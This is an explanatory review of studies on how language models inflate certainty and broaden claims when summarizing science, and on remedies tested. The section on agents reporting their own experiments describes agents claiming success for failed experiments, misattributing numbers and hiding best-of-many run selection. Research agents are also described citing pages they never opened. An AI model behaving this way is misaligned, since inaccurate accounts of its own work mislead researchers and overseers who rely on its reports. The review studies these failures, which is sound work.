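All five models had more lopsided ratios for abstracts than for single science findings, but the method used to measure the ratios for abstracts was the least tested. Belem and colleagues checked the X-ray version of the two-step judge on 160 constructed pairs, but they also used those pairs to refine its prompt, so the check was not independent. They had no such pairs for abstracts and call the results initial evidence.

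### Repeated paraphrasing

A finding often passes through several rewrites before it reaches a reader. To imitate this, the team had each model paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase its own output, and so on for five rounds. They compared every version with the original.

On radiology text, inflation kept rising. Claude Haiku 4.5 had inflated 20 percent of the sentences after one round and 40 percent after five, and by the fifth round each model's rate had grown by 13 to 20 percentage points. Deflation hardly changed, and sentences that had become firmer than their source rarely went back. Certainty often rose in small steps. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present".

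Inflation grows more slowly than simple compounding would predict. If each round independently inflated 20 percent of the sentences that were still intact, 0.8⁵ = 33 percent would remain intact after five rounds and 67 percent would be inflated, well above the 40 percent observed. The likely reason is that some sentences inflate more easily than others. Suppose, for illustration, that only half of them could inflate at all. A first-round rate of 20 percent overall would mean 40 percent of that half, and the total after five rounds would be 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵) = 46 percent, much closer to the observed figure. Compounding a single-pass rate across a chain of summaries will therefore probably overestimate the inflation.

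For science findings, almost all the distortion came in the first round, and both the upward and downward rates then levelled off. Belem and colleagues point out that the radiology texts contain about three times as many hedges per 100 words (4.84 against 1.54), which leaves more for later rounds to remove. But radiology sentences are also much shorter, at about 11 words against 29, so both fields have roughly half a hedge per sentence. Hedge density therefore doesn't obviously explain the difference between them.

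A standard check for lost meaning would have caught little of this. The team measured the versions' similarity with an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meaning. Similarity stayed high through all five rounds. Each chain used one model with one instruction, so the experiment can't show how certainty would change if a report went from one company's summarizer to another's and then to a person, as might happen in practice.

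### Why Claude looks worse here than in the audit

In Peters and Chin-Yee's audit, Claude models broadened the fewest conclusions and LLaMA 3.3 70B the most. In this study, Claude Haiku 4.5 inflated the certainty of half the findings it rewrote as news. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the audit measured how broad the claims were and this study measured how certain they sounded. Peters and Chin-Yee note that the broader claims they found often contained hedges such as "suggests" or "may". The summary about coffee and early heartbeats had gained a hedge, so a judge of certainty might well have scored it as less certain than its source.

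The opposite also occurs. One finding in the rewriting experiment was that the happiness people feel on having a child "may be strongest" at first, which Gemini paraphrased as "is strongest". The audit's coding would have found no change, because both versions are in the present tense and neither specifies how many parents it covers.

The tasks also differed, since the audit gave models no role, while the news task, which produced the most inflation, had them write as journalists. The Claude versions don't overlap either, since the latest one in the audit was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

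LLaMA 3.3 70B is the only model both teams tested. Belem's team had models paraphrase and summarize abstracts, the closest match to the audit's task. LLaMA inflated the certainty of 12 percent of the claims, and Claude Haiku 4.5 inflated 21 percent. Because the Claude versions differed and the judge was unvalidated, these results don't clearly reverse the audit's, but they are a good reason not to assume that a model with a low overgeneralization score also keeps hedges.

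### Why models strengthen claims

Shortening explains some of the inflation in certainty, but not most of it. Cutting words can remove hedges, and shorter rewrites were more likely to inflate certainty. But among rewrites within one word of the source's length, several models still strengthened 45 to 55 percent of the findings they rewrote as news, about as often as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did overall. Distortion increased when the team turned off randomness in word choice, so that randomness isn't the cause.

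Models may also be bad at matching words to degrees of certainty. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models sets of simulated forecasts, for example of floods or cancer. The models had to describe how likely each event was with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and then do the same for how uncertain the forecast was. They mostly gave the same answer to the same input, but their phrases did not reliably follow the order of the numbers, especially for uncertainty. Giving the models the summary statistics did not fix this, which suggests that the problem lies in choosing the words. Most of the models were small, and turning numbers into words is a different task from preserving an existing hedge. The result could help explain why summaries change how certain a finding sounds, but it does not explain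 why they usually make it sound more certain.

Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen claims more when they agree with them. They asked each model whether it supported or opposed each science finding and how firmly, then compared the answers with how the model had changed the claims. They found no meaningful correlation (about −0.1). A model's stated opinion may be a poor guide to whatever affects its writing, but the only direct test of this idea found evidence against it.

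The explanation that models imitate genre is better supported. Science journalists often drop hedges, radiologists have conventions for grading their doubt, and a model trained on both kinds of text could imitate each. This fits the higher distortion in news rewriting and openings like "Scientists have discovered". But genre can't fully explain the distortion, because models also distorted findings they only had to paraphrase. They also seemed to change certainty more often than journalists do. According to the same judge, the real news sentences about these findings differed in certainty from the papers in only 23.9 percent of cases, compared with 44 to 75 percent for the models.

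That comparison probably makes journalists look more accurate than they are. The team kept only findings whose news version other people had rated as a close match to the paper, which would tend to remove the most distorted news. The journalists also had more context and different instructions.

Another possible explanation is that models learn to overgeneralize from scientific writing. Peters, Krauss and Braganza proposed that scientists generalize automatically, and Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models could absorb this tendency much as they absorb social stereotypes. This remains conjecture, because the theory describes how scientists reason from their data, and nobody has shown that the tendency passes from training texts into summaries. The theory also covers only scope, so it doesn't predict that a model will change "may" to "is". And a model that only copied scientists' habits should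 generalize about as often as their abstracts do, but most models in the audit generalized more often.

The study of generics hints at how models might come to broaden claims. Peters and colleagues found that changing a claim from a generic to the past tense reduced its rated scope even less for ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek than for laypeople. If the models treat "was" and "is" as nearly interchangeable, they may not keep the past tense when they summarize. When the team asked which wording was best for reporting a result, ChatGPT-5 objected in one answer that hedging with "might" could "dilute the message" for non-experts. A model's explanation of its own choice is weak evidence of the cause, but training on human ratings could produce this kind of preference.

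Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, traced overconfidence in question answering to RLHF. In the GPT-3 and LLaMA 2 families, models without RLHF used more hedges than emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain", and the RLHF versions did the reverse.

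They also tested a reward model on questions about capital cities, and it gave plain answers an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In the human ratings used to train it, hedges appeared in 5.02 percent of the rejected texts and 4.47 percent of the chosen ones, a small gap. The raters didn't favour emphatic wording either, and seem to have preferred plain statements.

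A preference for plain statements could do a lot of harm in a summary. In a trivia game that Zhou and colleagues ran with 25 people, players relied on plain answers nearly 90 percent of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, and looked up about 90 percent of the hedged ones. Just deleting "may" from a claim can therefore make it sound as sure as adding "certainly" would. The preference doesn't explain every change, though, since Gemini turned "show" into "proves", which is stronger than plain wording.

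Newer reward models have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (March 2026) added expressions of uncertainty to some of the answers that reward models had to score. It reports that every model tested scored a direct wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one, and that accuracy fell by 22.6 percent on average when the correct answer was the hedged one.

This is the best-supported explanation of why certainty tends to rise, but little of the evidence comes from summarizing. Zhou and colleagues counted some human ratings of summaries, but their percentages combine these with ratings of chatbot answers. A rater who penalizes "I think it's Paris" may be reacting to an unhelpful answer, whereas the hedge in a research finding is part of what a summary should convey. Peters and Chin-Yee's audit offers some support, because ChatGPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only as a research preview, overgeneralized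 less than most other new models. They reason that a preview version may not yet have learned to please its users. But that is only one model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a finished product, overgeneralized even less.

The account also does not easily explain why GPT-5.4 weakened twice as many findings in the news task as it strengthened. Developers may now reward caution in some kinds of writing, but they rarely publish enough about their training for anyone to check. A more direct test would give a model the same rewriting task before and after RLHF. Belem and colleagues tested only models that had already been through RLHF, and they say their experiments do not establish it as the cause.

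## AI systems working from overstated, partial or multiple sources

The rewriting experiments gave each model a source text and judged its output against that text. In everyday use, the source is often worse. A model may have only an abstract that overstates its trial's results, a few lines from a search engine, or forty documents that disagree. A summary can match an overstated abstract exactly and still mislead readers, and when documents disagree, there is no single claim to match.

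### Abstracts that contain spin

In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether spin affects models as it affects clinicians. They gave 22 models the 30 pairs of cancer-trial abstracts from Boutron and colleagues' 2014 experiment. Each pair has one version with spin and one without. Both versions use names like "treatment A", which made it harder for the models to rely on what they had learned in training about a particular drug.

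The team first asked each model whether an abstract contained spin. Half of the abstracts did, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. The models averaged 67 percent, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 97 percent. Models specially trained on medical text (63 percent) did no better than open general-purpose models (64 percent). Some of the weakest models gave the same answer for every abstract.

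In a separate request, the team asked the models to rate how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10, as the clinicians had done. Spin raised the models' ratings by an average of 3.38 points, compared with only 0.71 points for the clinicians. All 22 models shifted more than the clinicians had, including those that were good at detecting spin.

Part of this shift may come from missing information rather than flattering language. One pair of passages described a trial that added "intervention A" to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix. The passage with spin emphasized a higher detection rate among women with mildly abnormal test results and left out the overall result. The passage without spin gave the rates for the whole trial, 21.8 and 19.9 percent, which did not differ significantly. GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit at 7 after the passage with spin and 3 after the one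 without it.

The shift also doesn't show which rating was wrong. Abstracts without spin often include the flat statement that treatment A "was not more effective", and in the trial of two invented back-pain drugs, most readers took similar wording as evidence of no advantage at all. If models do the same, some of the 3.38 points come from rating the abstracts without spin too low.

Yun and colleagues repeated the test on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research that contained spin, using GPT-4o to write the versions without it. Average accuracy in detecting spin fell to 60 percent, and the shift in rated benefit fell to 1.99 points. GPT-4o may have removed less spin than Boutron's team did by hand. No clinicians rated these abstracts, so the second test supports the direction of the first result but doesn't show how the size of the effect compares with that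 in people.

### Recognizing spin and repeating it

The team also had all 22 models rewrite the cancer abstracts for a fifth-grader (about age ten). Three models then rated the treatments' benefit from the rewrites alone. Their ratings were still higher when the original abstract had spin, by 2.47 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.59 for GPT-4o Mini and 4.32 for OpenBioLLM 70B, a medical model. The gap depended much more on which model rated the summary than on which model wrote it. No people rated the summaries, so the study can't show how much they would mislead a patient, or whether the rewriting made the spin stronger.

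Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified spin almost perfectly, yet spin still raised its benefit ratings. This can happen because a model has to compare an abstract's conclusion with its results to detect spin, but it can write a version for children without making that comparison. It only has to put the abstract into simpler words, and the conclusion is a convenient sentence to simplify. Each request was also separate, so a model that had correctly flagged an abstract didn't have that answer available when it wrote the summary.

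This explanation also fits the team's finding that the shift shrank when the prompt stated whether the abstract contained spin. That finding suggests that models can use this information but often don't look for it unless asked. In 2014, clinicians showed a milder version of the same split, rating the trials with spin as less rigorous but the treatments as more beneficial.

A plain-language summary that repeats an abstract's spin is faithful to the abstract but not warranted by the trial's results. A model instructed to match its source should therefore keep the overstatement, but a model instructed to tell readers what the trial found must correct it or at least point it out.

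### When a model has only the abstract

Publishers put many papers behind paywalls, so a model may have read only a study's abstract and not its discussion. Thelwall compared these sections using ratings from one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, for about 14,000 articles from eight journals. In the six journals outside the humanities and social sciences, discussions had a lower average rating than either abstracts or conclusions.

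Without the discussion, a model would therefore often miss the most cautious account of the result. But the model had the whole article when it rated each section. The experiment didn't test whether it would be more confident if given only the abstract, which is the question in the paper's title.

Thelwall didn't compare the ratings with human ones, arguing that this was unnecessary because the question is how a model interprets the text. That is reasonable for one model, but others may interpret the same sentences differently. All eight journals came from one publisher, MDPI. In seven of them, more than half of the sampled articles were excluded, usually because they lacked one of the sections.

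Abstracts may also be getting less cautious. For *SciZoom*, Jang, Lee and Choi (2026) assembled 44,946 papers from four machine-learning conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched the abstracts for ten hedging words, including "may", "suggest" and "likely". Abstracts of papers submitted before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had 1.88 hedges per 1,000 words and later ones had 1.45, a fall of 22.8 percent. Since the average abstract was 177 words long, that is a drop from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four. The frequency of assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" hardly changed.

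Jang and colleagues suspect that AI editing removed the hedges, but they divided the papers by date and didn't identify which ones a model had edited. Other changes after 2022 could have contributed, such as the topics people worked on or the competition for places. The mix of conferences also changed, but that can't explain the whole decline, because hedging fell by 31 percent within NeurIPS and 21 percent within ICLR, the two conferences with papers from both periods. The decline may also have begun earlier, since Thelwall cites Yao and colleagues, who found that hedging fell between 1997 and 2021 across 2,652 articles in *Science*.

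A rough calculation also suggests that AI editing was not the only cause. Jang and colleagues cite an estimate that models had substantially modified about 22.5 percent of computer science abstracts by September 2024. If the share was the same at these conferences and nothing else changed, the edited abstracts would have had to lose all their hedges for hedging to fall by 22.8 percent. The share may well be higher in machine learning, and it has probably grown, so AI editing could still account for much of the change.

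The paper argues that AI editing explains the decline in words like "may", because a change in research norms should also have made assertive words more common. That doesn't follow, since researchers could stop writing "may" without writing "demonstrate" more often. The results section says only that the pattern is "consistent with" AI-assisted writing, but the introduction presents it as evidence that "LLM-assisted writing produces more confident yet homogenized scientific prose". A model that summarized only the opening pages would report AI as the cause, even though the results section leaves the cause open.

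### Research agents that combine many sources

Research agents search for documents and write a report with citations. Their conclusions often don't match any single sentence in a source, so comparing sentences doesn't work for detecting overstatement. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, developed a score for such conclusions. They call a claim smoothed if it draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence, some of which support at least part of it, but the conclusion as a whole is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants.

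One report in their study compared two ways of building models that handle both text and images. It concluded that turning images into tokens, the units language models use to process text, "appears more promising" than an approach centred on Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The team checks such a claim in five steps.

1. **Extract the claims.** A model picks out the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, and copies each one with its hedges and conditions.
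2. **Collect evidence.** For each claim, the model goes through every cited document twice. The first pass looks for support. The second looks for anything a sceptic would raise, such as counterexamples, limits or the success of a rival method. In the example, the first pass found that people preferred images from Emu3, a token-based model, to those from a version of Stable Diffusion. The second found a table in which Emu3 scored lower than the same rival on an automatic test.
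3. **List the aspects.** The model lists the topics on which the documents bear on the claim, such as image quality or how well a method fits with existing language models, and merges duplicates.
4. **Sort the evidence.** Each piece of evidence goes under its topic, whether it helps or hurts the claim. The two results about Emu3 end up side by side.
5. **Score the claim.** A stronger model, GPT-5, works out the smallest change that would make the claim fit the evidence, and scores the claim from 1 to 5.

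| Score | Smallest change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat and leave the claim as it is |
| 3 | Change something important, such as the scope, the comparison or the confidence |
| 4 | Narrow or rebalance the whole conclusion |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

In the last step, GPT-5 must ignore outside knowledge and not simply count the items for and against a claim. A claim's wording determines what evidence can refute it. For example, one failure refutes the claim that a method always works, but not the claim that it can work.

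The team tested seven systems on four sets of questions. The largest set, ResearcherBench, has 65 open-ended questions about AI research. Luna and Sol are versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and QUEST and DR Tulu are open research agents.

| System | Mean score | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or 5 | Documents per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.93 | 27% | 2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.95 | 29% | 3% | 9 |
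| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.36 | 52% | 4% | 19 |
| QUEST | 2.50 | 55% | 12% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.52 | 60% | 6% | 22 |
| DR Tulu | 2.57 | 61% | 7% | 17 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.27 | 93% | 35% | 39 |

The results were similar in the other three sets, where 23 to 32 percent of claims from the two GPT systems scored 3 or more, compared with 85 to 92 percent for Gemini Deep Research.

Some of the overgeneralization came from combining sources. One report named three techniques that each make a model more efficient to run and concluded that together they would keep response times from growing. The cited documents supported each technique in some setting, but none reported a test of all three together (score 3). A fact-checker who looked up each technique separately would have found support for it. Other claims dropped the conditions on a result, as a single-source summary might. One stated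 that vision models built on self-attention need far fewer parameters and are less prone to overfitting, but the documents showed that these models often have as many parameters or more and can overfit more easily on small datasets (score 4).

The wording of a question may also have led agents to drop caveats. When asked which of two approaches looked more promising, and why, agents tended to pick one and leave out the qualifications that made the choice difficult. The team noticed this while reading the reports but didn't test whether rewording the questions would change it.

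### How far to trust the smoothing scores

Two of the researchers scored 73 of the claims without knowing which system had written them. Their scores matched on 58 percent of the claims and were within one point on 96 percent. GPT-5 agreed with the first researcher about as closely as the two researchers agreed with each other. But GPT-5 flagged claims it scored 3 or more, and the first researcher scored only 62 percent of those claims that high.

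The human scores also put the systems closer together than GPT-5's scores did. The 73 claims came from Luna, DR Tulu and Gemini Deep Research. GPT-5 scored Gemini an average of 1.33 points higher than Luna, while the first human scorer put the difference at 0.75. When the team tried models from Google and Anthropic as judges, they ranked the three systems in the same order with gaps at least as wide, so the order doesn't seem to depend on GPT-5 favouring Luna, which is also an OpenAI model. The order is therefore more reliable than the size of the gaps in the table, though it rests on few claims.

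Gemini Deep Research also cited the most documents, which gives a sceptical reader more to find. Across systems, reports with more citations tended to score higher, though the correlation (0.37) fell just short of statistical significance. Within a single system the correlation was close to zero (0.03), so the number of documents probably doesn't explain the ranking by itself.

Agents also cited many pages that they hadn't opened. On ResearcherBench, Luna opened 95 of its 496 cited documents (19 percent) and Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (2 percent). In about two-thirds of the reports, neither opened any page. Luna worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, or roughly a hundred words, which is shorter than an abstract. The score compares claims with the full documents, so some smoothed claims may be fair summaries of the snippets by agents that never saw the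 caveats further down the page. Readers are misled either way, because a citation suggests that the report's writer has read the source.

### Agents that report their own experiments

Some AI agents run experiments and then write the paper. The paper should match the logs and result files from those experiments, but few readers will open them.

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe four attempts to have AI systems turn a machine-learning idea into a paper. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and evaluated the work, and Anthropic's Claude Code ran the experiments and wrote them up. Three attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper that was accepted at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required first authors to be AI systems.

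In these attempts, the models repeatedly reported success when an experiment had clearly failed. Trehan and Chopra found that the evaluating agent relied on reports written while the experiments ran and didn't check the raw logs. Those reports emphasized positive indicators, so the evaluation did too. A journalist working from a press release can repeat its emphasis in the same way, but here models from different companies can write both the source and the summary. The drafts also contained new claims, such as "the first ever paper" in a field, which people had to tone down.

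Trehan and Chopra think RLHF probably caused the optimism by rewarding models for pleasing people, but they didn't test this. Their account shows that such a system can produce inflated reports and suggests how, though they didn't count how often each failure occurred.

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) counted errors in papers from a public benchmark called *Into the Unknown*, in which nine agents each wrote follow-up papers to fifteen scientific studies. An AI judge passed only 21 of the 135 submissions on research integrity. People tend to describe such failures as invented data. To check this, the team looked for 256 numbers from 18 submissions in the agents' own result files.

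About four in five of the numbers that lacked proper support were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. For example, one paper reported that a method "obtains" 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the files, and the closest match was a configuration setting. Other numbers were real results with the wrong label, such as a standard deviation labeled as a mean.

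When a report attributes a number to the wrong run, the number is still accurate to four decimal places, but its scope is wrong. This resembles the loss of a scope qualifier, because the description of a run limits what its result can show, just as "through 26 weeks" limits the result on dulaglutide. A simple check that only looked for each number somewhere in the files would have accepted 87 to 95 percent of the misattributed numbers.

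The overall pass rate is less certain than the kind of error. GPT-6 Astra judged the papers, but it was also one of the nine agents and passed more often than any other (11 of its 15 papers). When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions, it ranked the developers' agents in the same order but passed twice as many papers. The labelled numbers come from one benchmark, and team members labelled them, though two members agreed closely on the 48 numbers they both labelled (kappa 0.89).

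A report can also mislead when its numbers are correct and correctly labelled. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Owen in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all. Without the selection that the task didn't allow, little of the claimed improvement remained. The missing caveat was the number of attempts behind each result, which checking the reported figures would not have revealed.

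### Why more caveats don't make a better report

An agent can also write too many caveats. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which researchers gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers they had written. The agent had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The researchers then reviewed its papers as they would a conference submission and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

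The agents had asked AI reviewers for feedback over dozens of rounds, and those reviews raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings and continuing in the same direction. Even with these caveats, the papers presented negative results from undersized experiments as substantive findings, and the reviewers thought the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

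The AI-written papers also scored only 1 and 2 out of 4 for clarity, and reviewers described dense writing in which it was hard to tell what mattered. The extra caveats may have contributed, but the scores can't separate their effect from that of other faults in the prose. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same failures.

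The smoothing score wouldn't catch this problem because it only penalizes claims that are too strong for the evidence. A claim that is far too weak can still score a perfect 1, so an agent could do well by hedging everything. Luna and Sol had the lowest smoothing scores, and other studies found that recent GPT models often weaken scientific claims without good reason. Those studies tested different GPT versions on different tasks, so Luna and Sol may have been more accurate rather than more hedged. To find out, someone would have to score the same reports for claims weaker than their sources support.

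A caveat is useful when readers can tell from it which conclusion to avoid. If an experiment was too small to answer its question, an agent should report that instead of the finding. When agents keep the finding and add a list of limitations, readers have to work out for themselves that there is no result.

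## Tests of ways to keep the caveats

Adding a sentence to the prompt that asks for an accurate summary is the easiest remedy, but it made most models' summaries broader in the 2025 audit by Peters and Chin-Yee.

### Asking for accuracy

The audit compared three prompts. The simple prompt asked only for a summary. The systematic prompt added "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", which had performed best in an earlier comparison of prompts. The accuracy prompt included "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing". The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts had a generalized conclusion. Twenty of the abstracts themselves had one.

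| Model | Simple | Systematic | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Overall, the accuracy prompt roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95 percent confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The probability rose less. Across all rows of the table, the share of summaries that generalized went from 53 percent (315 of 600) to 64 percent (386 of 600).

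The systematic prompt made no significant difference on average because its effects varied so much between models. LLaMA 3.3 produced 13 fewer generalized summaries with it, and DeepSeek produced 22 more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that produced fewer generalized summaries with the accuracy prompt, and its drop of seven could be chance.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the accuracy prompt backfired the way trying not to think of a pink elephant does, though they haven't tested this. A simpler possibility is that the prompt doesn't mention overgeneralization. "Enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" may not be inaccurate, so a model can avoid inaccuracies without putting back the 90 days. That would explain why the prompt didn't help, but not why it did harm. The harm might come from longer summaries. A summary counted as generalized if even one result in it was, so if the prompt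 led models to write more, each summary had more chances to be counted.

Jaaouine and King (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, tried seven prompting methods on eight abstracts about yeast biotechnology. Two of the methods repeated one or two key sentences from the abstract in the prompt. Repeating the sentence that contains the qualifiers is sensible, but they scored the summaries by similarity to the source, and that score can stay high even when hedges disappear.

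### Asking for the same certainty

Belem and colleagues added three instructions, one at a time, to their prompts for science findings: preserve the original's meaning, do not hallucinate (make up content), and preserve the original's degree of certainty. With all three, the models changed the certainty of 40.1 percent of paraphrased findings, down from 50.6 percent, and 41.9 percent of findings rewritten as news, down from 64.3 percent.

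The instructions therefore removed most of the extra distortion from writing as a journalist, but much less of the distortion in ordinary paraphrases. Some of the remaining 40 percent is probably noise from the judge.

In paraphrases, the first two instructions lowered the share of strengthened findings only from 26.7 to 24.6 percent. Adding the instruction about certainty lowered it to 19.4 percent. Subtracting these figures from the totals shows that the share of weakened findings fell only from 23.9 to 20.7 percent. With all three instructions, the models weakened findings about as often as they strengthened them.

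Overstatements and understatements can cancel out in an average and still mislead readers. If 100 people each read one rewritten finding, and 20 of the findings are too firm, 20 are too weak and 60 are right, the average error could be zero, but 40 people have the wrong impression. An overstatement that one doctor reads about a drug isn't corrected by an understatement that a colleague reads about another drug. Readers who know that summaries tend to overstate can discount them a little, but no such rule works when the errors go both ways.

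Belem and colleagues tested the instructions only on single sentences, and tested the one about certainty only in combination with the other two. Their results don't show how it would work alone or in a summary of a whole paper. Still, adding it helped with certainty, while a general request for accuracy didn't help with scope. An instruction to keep the population, dose and time period might work better than a general request, but neither team tried one.

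Peters and Chin-Yee propose that developers automatically rewrite users' prompts to request results in the past tense. They didn't test this, and it would improve their score almost by definition, because the score depends largely on verb tense. "Dulaglutide was an effective and safe treatment for youths with type 2 diabetes" would count as restricted, though it still lacks the dose, the 26-week period and the placebo comparison.

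### Lowering the temperature

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend a temperature of 0 for important summaries. They report that the odds of a summary containing a generalized conclusion were 76 percent lower at this setting than at 0.7. If 60 percent of summaries at 0.7 contained such a conclusion, about 26 percent would at 0.

Belem and colleagues found that making word choice less random distorted certainty more, although lower temperatures had reduced other kinds of distortion in earlier experiments by other teams. They usually ran the models at a temperature of 1 with the least likely words ruled out. When they switched to greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely word, distortion of certainty rose by 9 to 20 percent, depending on the model. Most of the additional changes made claims sound more certain.

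Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict.

- **What they measured.** A model could keep "was" and still drop "may", so a lower temperature could improve the audit's score and worsen the certainty score in the same summary.
- **The task.** When a model summarizes an abstract, the likeliest next word may often be the abstract's own, which would preserve the tense. Belem's team asked for fresh wording or a journalist's version, where the likeliest choice may be a stock phrase such as "researchers have discovered".
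- **The comparison.** One team compared 0 with 0.7, and the other compared it with 1.
- **The models.** Only LLaMA 3.3 appears in both studies. It had the largest increase in distortion under greedy decoding, but the audit's results for it come from a temperature of 0.7.
- **The amount of data.** Only 400 of the audit's 4,300 abstract summaries came from temperature 0, so the estimate depends on how well the analysis separated the setting from the models that used it.

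The explanation about copying is a guess, but it would be easy to test by running the same models on the same abstracts at both temperature settings and scoring the summaries for scope and certainty. For now, the best reason to use temperature 0 is that it makes summaries easier to reproduce, though it may or may not make them more careful.

### Warning a model about spin

A model that keeps its source's wording will also keep any spin in it. Yun and colleagues tested prompts meant to stop overstated abstracts from raising models' ratings of a treatment. The table shows how much higher the models rated a treatment's benefit, on a scale of 0 to 10, when the abstract had spin.

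| Prompt | Cancer abstracts | Abstracts from three other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the treatment | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| Rate it, given the model's own earlier verdict on spin | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| Rate it, given the correct verdict on spin | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| Look for spin, then rate it, in one request | 1.14 | Smaller improvement |

Having the models look for spin first cut the difference on the cancer abstracts by two-thirds, to not much more than the 0.71 points that Boutron's team had found among clinicians. Verdicts that the models had given in a separate request helped less on the cancer abstracts and not at all on the others, where the models were worse at detecting spin. Giving the models the correct verdict helped with both sets, but an expert must already have checked the abstract.

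A smaller difference also doesn't guarantee better judgement, since a model could get there by rating every treatment low. Giving the model the correct verdict may not narrow the difference either. In the trial of colposcopy, GPT-4o Mini had rated the benefit at 7 with spin and 3 without. When the team supplied the correct verdicts, it rated them 6 and 2, which left the difference unchanged. The ratings moved closer together, to 4 and 2, only when the model looked for spin in the same request.

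Yun and colleagues tested these prompts on ratings, not on the wording of summaries. A natural next test would be to have a model compare an abstract's conclusion with its main result before summarizing it, and then to check whether the summary still repeats the spin.

### Checking a summary claim by claim

Prompts are meant to prevent errors before a model writes a summary. A person or a second model can also check the finished summary against the source in four steps.

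1. Split the summary into separate claims.
2. Find the source sentence behind each claim.
3. Compare the two for scope, certainty and causal wording.
4. Go back through the source and look for caveats that have no counterpart in the summary.

An invented finding reads, "Over eight weeks, night-shift nurses who took 20-minute naps at work reported fewer medication errors than those who did not. Naps may improve alertness, but the nurses chose for themselves whether to nap." A model's summary of it contains two claims: "Napping at work makes nurses more alert and reduces medication errors."

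| Claim in the summary | Source | Scope | Certainty | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Napping at work makes nurses more alert | Second sentence | No broader | Lost "may" | Causal in both |
| Napping at work reduces medication errors | First sentence | Lost the night shift, the eight weeks and the length of the naps; "reported" errors became errors | No hedge in either | A difference between groups became an effect |

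In the fourth step, the checker finds that the summary leaves out "the nurses chose for themselves whether to nap". This is the most important loss, because nurses on quieter shifts may have had more time to nap and fewer chances to make mistakes. A checker who stopped after the third step would see that the causal wording had changed, but not why that matters.

A better summary would be "Night-shift nurses who chose to nap at work reported fewer medication errors over eight weeks." It has 15 words, compared with 11 in the faulty one. It leaves out the speculation about alertness to save space, and leaving it out does less harm than stating it as fact.

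Belem's team automated part of this procedure for whole texts. Their judge compared the certainty of matched claims, but not their scope or causal wording, and it didn't count dropped claims as distortion. For X-ray reports, the judge started from the sentences in the rewrite, so it would miss any source sentence that the rewrite had dropped. A tool for finding lost caveats would also have to start from the source and report whatever the rewrite left out.

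### How reliable are automatic checks?

The older classifiers give almost every sentence a high score, so they mostly fail to detect when a summary overstates a finding. Belem and colleagues tested the best one on sentences edited to sound weaker or stronger. The score could change by up to 2 points in either direction, but the median change was −1.03 for weakened sentences and only 0.04 for strengthened ones.

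Comparing two texts directly works better, but the judge sometimes gave contradictory answers when the team swapped the texts' order. This happened with 7 to 13 percent of the paraphrases and 10 to 18 percent of the news rewrites, depending on the model that wrote them. The team then used a stronger model, GPT-5.1, to judge these cases, but its answers were still inconsistent for a third of them.

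People also have trouble with small differences. Annotators in the main study agreed only weakly. Three of the researchers agreed well on pairs with a deliberate change in certainty (kappa about 0.74) but poorly on pairs designed to match (about 0.22). A practical checker should therefore flag only clear changes, although slight ones can add up over several rewrites.

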